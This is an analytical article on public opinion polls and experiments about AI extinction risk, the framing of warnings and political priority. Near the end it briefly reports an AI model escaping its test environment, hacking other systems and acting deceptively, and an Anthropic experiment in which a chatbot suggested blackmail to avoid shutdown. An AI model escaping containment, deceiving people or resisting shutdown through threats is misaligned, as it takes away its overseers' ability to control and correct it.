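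Questions about the most likely cause measure how people rank AI against other threats, not how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who thought AI had a one in five chance of ending humanity, and nuclear war a one in four chance, would not choose AI if allowed only one answer. Rethink Priorities has also asked people directly for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was about 15 per cent, so campaigners and sceptics could each quote the figure that suited them.

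### One public, seven percentages

Most headlines about public fear of AI come from questions with no numbers in them. As the table shows, polls with quite different results may reflect similar opinions. All the figures are for Americans, but The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed only registered voters.

| What the question asked | Measures | Share (%) | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the most likely cause of extinction | Belief, as a rank | 4 | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
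| AI is among the three most likely causes | Belief, as a rank | 16 | YouGov, August 2025 |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | Belief | 22 | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Belief | 27 | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
| There is at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | Belief | About 67 | Politico, September 2026 |
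| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Worry | 73 | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| AI is one of my two top issues | Priority | 6 | The Argument, May–June 2026 |

Events between 2023 and 2026 explain some of the spread, but The Argument's 27 per cent and Politico's two thirds are only about three months apart. The polls also asked about different levels of risk. A person would normally call extinction "likely" only if they put the chance above half, while a "moderate" chance could be 10 per cent. Politico asked whether AI "could" destroy humanity. Quinnipiac asked about the weakest claim, that future systems could potentially threaten human survival, and someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent can sincerely be very concerned about that.

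Agree-or-disagree questions also distort results, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads to them. In 2023 Rethink Priorities showed people the one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of AI companies, that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. The statement mentions no competing problems apart from pandemics and nuclear war, so people can agree without giving up any other priority. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because 36 per cent of those who disagreed said that other priorities were more important, which a person can believe while still thinking the danger is real.

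### September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Coxon said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Others had left AI companies with public warnings before, including Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Coxon's resignation, though, came at almost the same time as an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the essay.

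Several polls followed within three weeks. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports Politico's survey of over 2,000 adults. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17 per cent who were "almost certain". Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. The question was about belief, not worry, so these answers do not show that anybody was terrified.

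CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to choose between the two, so the 52 per cent may include people who were very worried about both but slightly more worried about misuse.

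People's answers about what to do also depended on the options they were given. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many who supported a pause in Politico's poll might have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

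Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Only 26 per cent of Politico's respondents thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If most people distrust these executives and still accept that AI is dangerous, their belief probably doesn't depend on what the executives say. Some may think AI is dangerous because these executives control it.

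It is harder to say whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, suggests that they might have. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a rise in Britain too. But 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its March poll, when it had already reported that Americans' views of AI were worsening as they used it more. People may have become more worried about human survival without changing their view of AI in daily life. To find out, a pollster would need to have asked similar samples the same question about survival shortly before and after Coxon resigned.

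A poll's publication date can also make its results look like a response to events that happened after the data was collected. Chapman University published its 2026 survey in October, a month after the warnings. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) points out that Chapman had collected the data in the spring.

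Marketplace also notes that AI fears had never reached the top ten before. However, Chapman's complete list for 2025 had only one question about AI, on replacing workers, so neither of the two high-ranking fears could have been on it. Both surveys asked about AI replacing workers, a fear that ranked 17th in 2025 and somewhere in the top 25 in 2026. The share of respondents with this fear had risen only slightly between 2024 and 2025, from 46.8 per cent in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) to 49.2 per cent. The ranks are not very precise. In 2025, only six percentage points separated the third fear from the twelfth, and the survey's margin of error was about four.

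Two AI fears ranked above a loved one becoming seriously ill, based on how many people chose "afraid" or "very afraid" for each. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, treats this as a comparison of how scared people are. But a parent could be mildly afraid of AI's effect on elections and unable to sleep for fear of a child's illness, and the survey would count both fears equally. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned that the top ten gave an incomplete picture, since many other fears had fallen that year.

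### Liberals and conservatives

Liberals have become more worried about AI than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were concerned. In YouGov's poll later that month, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

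The gap is smaller on some other questions. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Donald Trump's. The two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain" of it.

The gap was reversed on YouGov's 2025 question about the most likely causes of extinction, with 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats choosing AI. Respondents had three choices, and Democrats who feared AI could easily have used all of theirs on other threats. Among Democrats, 56 per cent picked climate change and 35 per cent a pandemic, compared with 12 and 19 per cent of Republicans.

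Cultural theory, which holds that people fear what threatens their preferred social order, could explain why liberals have become more worried about AI. As AI companies grew richer and more powerful, egalitarians would find it easier to believe that the companies' products were dangerous. Party loyalty is a simpler explanation, since a Republican president has presented American leadership in AI as a national goal. The two explanations predict different reactions among liberals to a Democratic president who supported the industry, but nobody can test that yet.

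Whatever the cause, the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has tired of these warnings. Over the three years of warnings from scientists and executives between the two YouGov figures, liberals became more concerned and conservatives did not become noticeably less so.

Answers to a broader question have changed little since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, used the same question. Nearly all the increase came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Later warnings have neither reduced nor increased this concern, though a question about daily life is a poor test of beliefs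 about extinction.

### Belief without priority

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that people can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without making it a priority. In its poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25 per cent thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

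These figures also show how weakly the belief is related to the priority. If 27 per cent think extinction likely and 25 per cent think so without making AI a top issue, then only about 2 per cent do both. That is

2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7 per cent

of the people who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73 put AI in their top two, or between 5 and 6 per cent. Rounding makes both numbers rough, but someone who thinks that AI will probably end humanity seems hardly more likely to treat it as a leading political issue than someone who doesn't. If that is right, campaigners who convince more people of the danger may not raise its priority much.

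"Don't care" is too strong, though. A voter who ranked AI third, after the cost of living and healthcare, would count as not caring. People may also rank an issue low because they doubt politicians can do anything about it, or expect the catastrophe to be a long way off. And some probably said "likely" without much thought.

The rest may have a high threshold for what should come first. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority, the typical answer was higher than 15 per cent, Rethink Priorities' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. These were different people answering different questions, but taken at face value, the typical person would think the risk substantial but too small to come first. The low priority would then be consistent with people's beliefs, even if a philosopher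 who multiplied 15 per cent by 8 billion lives would find the threshold absurdly high.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger from AI stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular but were a poor guide to how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Voters in the AI poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority.

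People readily support precautions when they don't have to rank them against anything else. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. A politician could pass such a rule without annoying many voters, but might not win many votes for it.

Voters in the November 2026 midterm elections had to weigh AI against every other issue. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Many of those measures were about data centres, and opponents mostly cited the centres' effects on electricity bills, water and air rather than the possibility of extinction.

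### The same people interviewed twice

Most of these polls use a new sample each time, so they can't show whether individuals have changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Both rounds came before the September warnings, and neither included a question about extinction.

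In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years was 42 per cent in the first round and 39 per cent in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months. It rose by about the same amount among those interviewed twice, so the increase didn't come from a change in who took part.

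People can thus become much more opposed to data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI. A data centre affects the people who live near it, and they can object at a planning hearing, whereas warnings of extinction rarely give people anything they can do.

The average stayed steady even though individual answers changed a good deal. Individuals' answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 between the rounds, so the first answer accounts for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the second. Some people became more pessimistic, others became less so, and some no doubt gave a slightly different answer for no particular reason. Stable polls therefore can't rule out that a minority has grown tired of warnings about AI while as many other people have become alarmed.

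### People who use AI often

Chapman's 2026 survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less, according to Marketplace. Its presenter couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity with AI makes people trust it or whether optimists use it more. Annenberg's figures from June and July show the same pattern, but only up to a point.

| Share expecting AI to have a negative effect on | People who had not used AI in the past month (%) | Heavy users (%) |
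|---|---|---|
| The country overall | 54 | 29 |
| Education and skills | 49 | 31 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 55 |
| Jobs | 58 | 57 |
| Privacy and data security | 68 | 69 |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about the country and about education, but no more so about jobs or privacy. If using AI had made them trust it in general, or if they were just more cheerful people, they should have been more hopeful on every topic. They may have learned from experience that AI helps them study or write, but that experience wouldn't show them what companies do with their data.

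There is also some sign that critics stopped using AI between the two rounds. The share of people who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent, and the share of these non-users who were negative about AI's effect on the country rose from 46 to 54 per cent. If people who dislike AI stop using it, non-users will look more worried even if using AI does not reduce worry. However, there were only 195 non-users in the first round and 253 in the second, so their change of opinion could be due to chance.

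Fear for society also differs from fear for oneself. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 62 per cent of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22 per cent of those in work were very or fairly worried about their own jobs. Such personal worry may be growing. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for Gallup that 27 per cent of workers worry that technology will make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Such worries are more likely to become political priorities, because people already vote on jobs.

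### What AI researchers worry about

The public's greater concern about misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, resembles what AI researchers have reported. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Of the dangers on their list, the spread of false information, for instance through faked videos, worried the most researchers, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large majorities said the same about two other kinds of misuse, the manipulation of public opinion and authoritarian rulers' use of AI to control their populations.

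The researchers' median estimate for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent, a third of the public's median in Rethink Priorities' survey. The public's median forecast for nuclear war is also higher than the experts'. The public may be overestimating both risks, or using percentages more loosely than experts do. The researchers answered before most of today's AI systems existed, so their estimates may have changed.

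Wording affects specialists' answers too. Grace's team asked some of the researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI. The median answer was 5 per cent to the first question and 10 per cent to the second, although the second outcome can't be more likely because it is one way for the first to happen.

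## Experiments with warnings about AI

Polls can show that people have become more worried about AI, but not that warnings caused the worry, because using AI, hearing about layoffs and following politics could also have affected it. Researchers can isolate a warning's effect by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with people who didn't see it. Several teams have done this with headlines, job forecasts and political statements. Others have questioned the same people before and after a warning, which is easier to arrange but harder to interpret.

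### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments to test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

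The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| What people rated about present harms | Scale | First test | June 2024 |
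|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

After correction for the many tests, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly different from zero, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in June. Judging by the published p-values, the June experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on either ten-point scale unlikely. Half of the May participants were British, but all of the June participants were American, so an effect only in Britain is still possible.

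Hoes and Gilardi call these ratings "concern", but they are closer to beliefs about what AI can and will do. Participants also didn't have to choose what to read. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects in both, even if readers can worry about more than one risk at once. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

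### Longer reading

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about AI catastrophe. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found that it hardly did. They used the alarming articles to check that a single reading could change opinions at all.

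After reading articles that warned about AI, participants became more negative about its effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident that testing can make it safe (Bayes factor 37). These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. The evidence on whether participants became more worried about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive, although this worry is much closer to what campaigners want people to take from such articles.

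The result for safety testing is less certain than it looks, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading, which could explain part of the change. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers' later answers only with their earlier ones, although another 718 people in the study had read neutral articles and could have served as a comparison group.

### Forecasts of lost jobs

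In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether American adults would worry more about AI taking jobs if they were told it would happen sooner. Of the 2,440 participants, three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the forecasts taken together raised concern about technological unemployment but did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. The earlier dates generally did not cause more concern than the later ones.

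UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release, adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own. Its title is misleading, since the experiment tested how much a short text changes people's worry, not how worried they were to begin with. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the worry was about losing jobs within ten years, so it is odd that the most distant date had the most effect. Menon and Zhang suspect that 2060 sounded more believable. The pattern may also be due to chance, because a significant result for one date and not the others doesn't show that the dates had different effects.

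Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. However, an average effect near zero can hide larger changes. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation and jobs. This reduced their concerns overall, but shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

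### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

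Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent because they use the middle of each range. With ranges this wide, any rise in the median had to be at least 20 points. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

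This audience was not typical of the public. People who attend a talk about a book with that title probably take the idea seriously already, and their median before the talk was more than three times the 15 per cent that Rethink Priorities found among the public. People who consider the idea absurd probably did not attend, and the talk might have moved them less or made them more dismissive. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left unimpressed, the reported rise is too large even for the people who attended.

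Without a control group, it is also unclear why the answers changed. People who answer the same question again after listening to Soares know which answer he would prefer, and an hour spent thinking about any danger might make it seem more likely. Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are 3,734 times as probable if upward shifts are more common than downward ones as they are if both are equally common. That makes chance a poor explanation, but the figure would be just as high if politeness caused every shift. A second audience that heard either a different talk or a critic of the book would have helped to separate these causes.

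The changes were largest among newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The arguments may have persuaded people who hadn't heard them before, but newcomers may also be more willing to defer to a speaker. Nobody asked them again a month later to see whether the changes lasted.

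### Extinction or nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case against leading with extinction in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. They argue that years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They therefore recommend that campaigns start with jobs and children. Once governments require safety testing, audits and liability to address those concerns, they argue, the same rules could be extended to catastrophic risks.

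In October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time seeing four messages and picking the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. The Centre for Future Generations' summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, says existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the full paper it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

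This method ranks messages against one another, so it would put jobs first and existential risk last whether all 18 messages worked well or none did. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked what they did. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the psychological explanations apply to AI. Experiments on frightening messages in general have mostly found small effects in the intended direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reminders of death make people shut out a warning. The paper also describes the film *The Day After* as a success made possible by memories of the Second World War, but national polls at the time found that it changed few opinions.

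Events since November 2025 have fit the paper's claim about mobilisation better than its finding on existential risk. It found no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk, but by September 2026 many more liberals were worried about AI ending humanity than in 2023. Few voters made AI a top issue in The Argument's poll, and in the November 2026 elections it mattered mostly in local votes on data centres. Electricity bills and water are certainly nearer harms than extinction, but they were not among the six themes in the test, and voting against a data centre does little to make AI companies test their models. The hoped-for spread from near harms to catastrophic ones has therefore yet to happen.

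A newer test suggests that campaigners may be able to warn about both present problems and catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems and then moving on to catastrophe. In July the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August it instead described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded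 like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

This result fits the idea that people judge from examples, and it counts against relying on the authority of chief executives. But Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the scores, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. For example, the August version admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive.

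Participants in July had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most of 1,007 likely voters likewise preferred safety measures to a ban on AI or no rules. Support for safety rules may therefore already be too high for warnings to raise it much.

### Videos and views

Other campaigners have chosen to talk openly about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for people who make online videos, and a Future of Life Institute programme that has funded 30 media projects. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but one video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million.

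Views measure attention, which can depend on one word in a video's title. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from Anthropic's paper, and then reached 10 million views. Nobody knows how many of those viewers believed it, or how many would have been more concerned by a video about jobs. Even Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

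Two supporters of AI safety work, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, have tried to compare such channels by their value for money, roughly as

value = minutes watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message

and then dividing by cost. The last three factors are judgements rather than measurements. A reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, objects that minutes watched are the wrong starting point if the aim is to get people to act. An advocate's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, does report that short explanations raised both concern and support for regulation, but it had only 100 participants.

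### From agreeing to acting

The best evidence on whether warnings lead people to act comes from a study of AI and jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. One group read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs, another read that they would create jobs, and a third read a balanced statement. A control group read nothing. The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in percentage points.

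| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention but did not make people more willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but the reduction came from the other two statements.

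About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. About 3 per cent signed when they got the link at the end of the survey, roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. That gap is a reason for caution about every study that asks people what a message would make them do, including the test of 18 messages. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so they don't know whether the pessimistic statement affected signing.

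The effect on policy views had also disappeared when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. That sample was probably large enough to detect a gap of nearly seven points if one had remained.

Most of these studies didn't record whether people took any action, even one as small as signing a petition. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes but left the results out of their article's main text. None of the studies measured whether a warning led people to give money, attend a meeting or change their vote. None gave the same people repeated warnings either, so they can't show whether warnings about AI become less effective with repetition.
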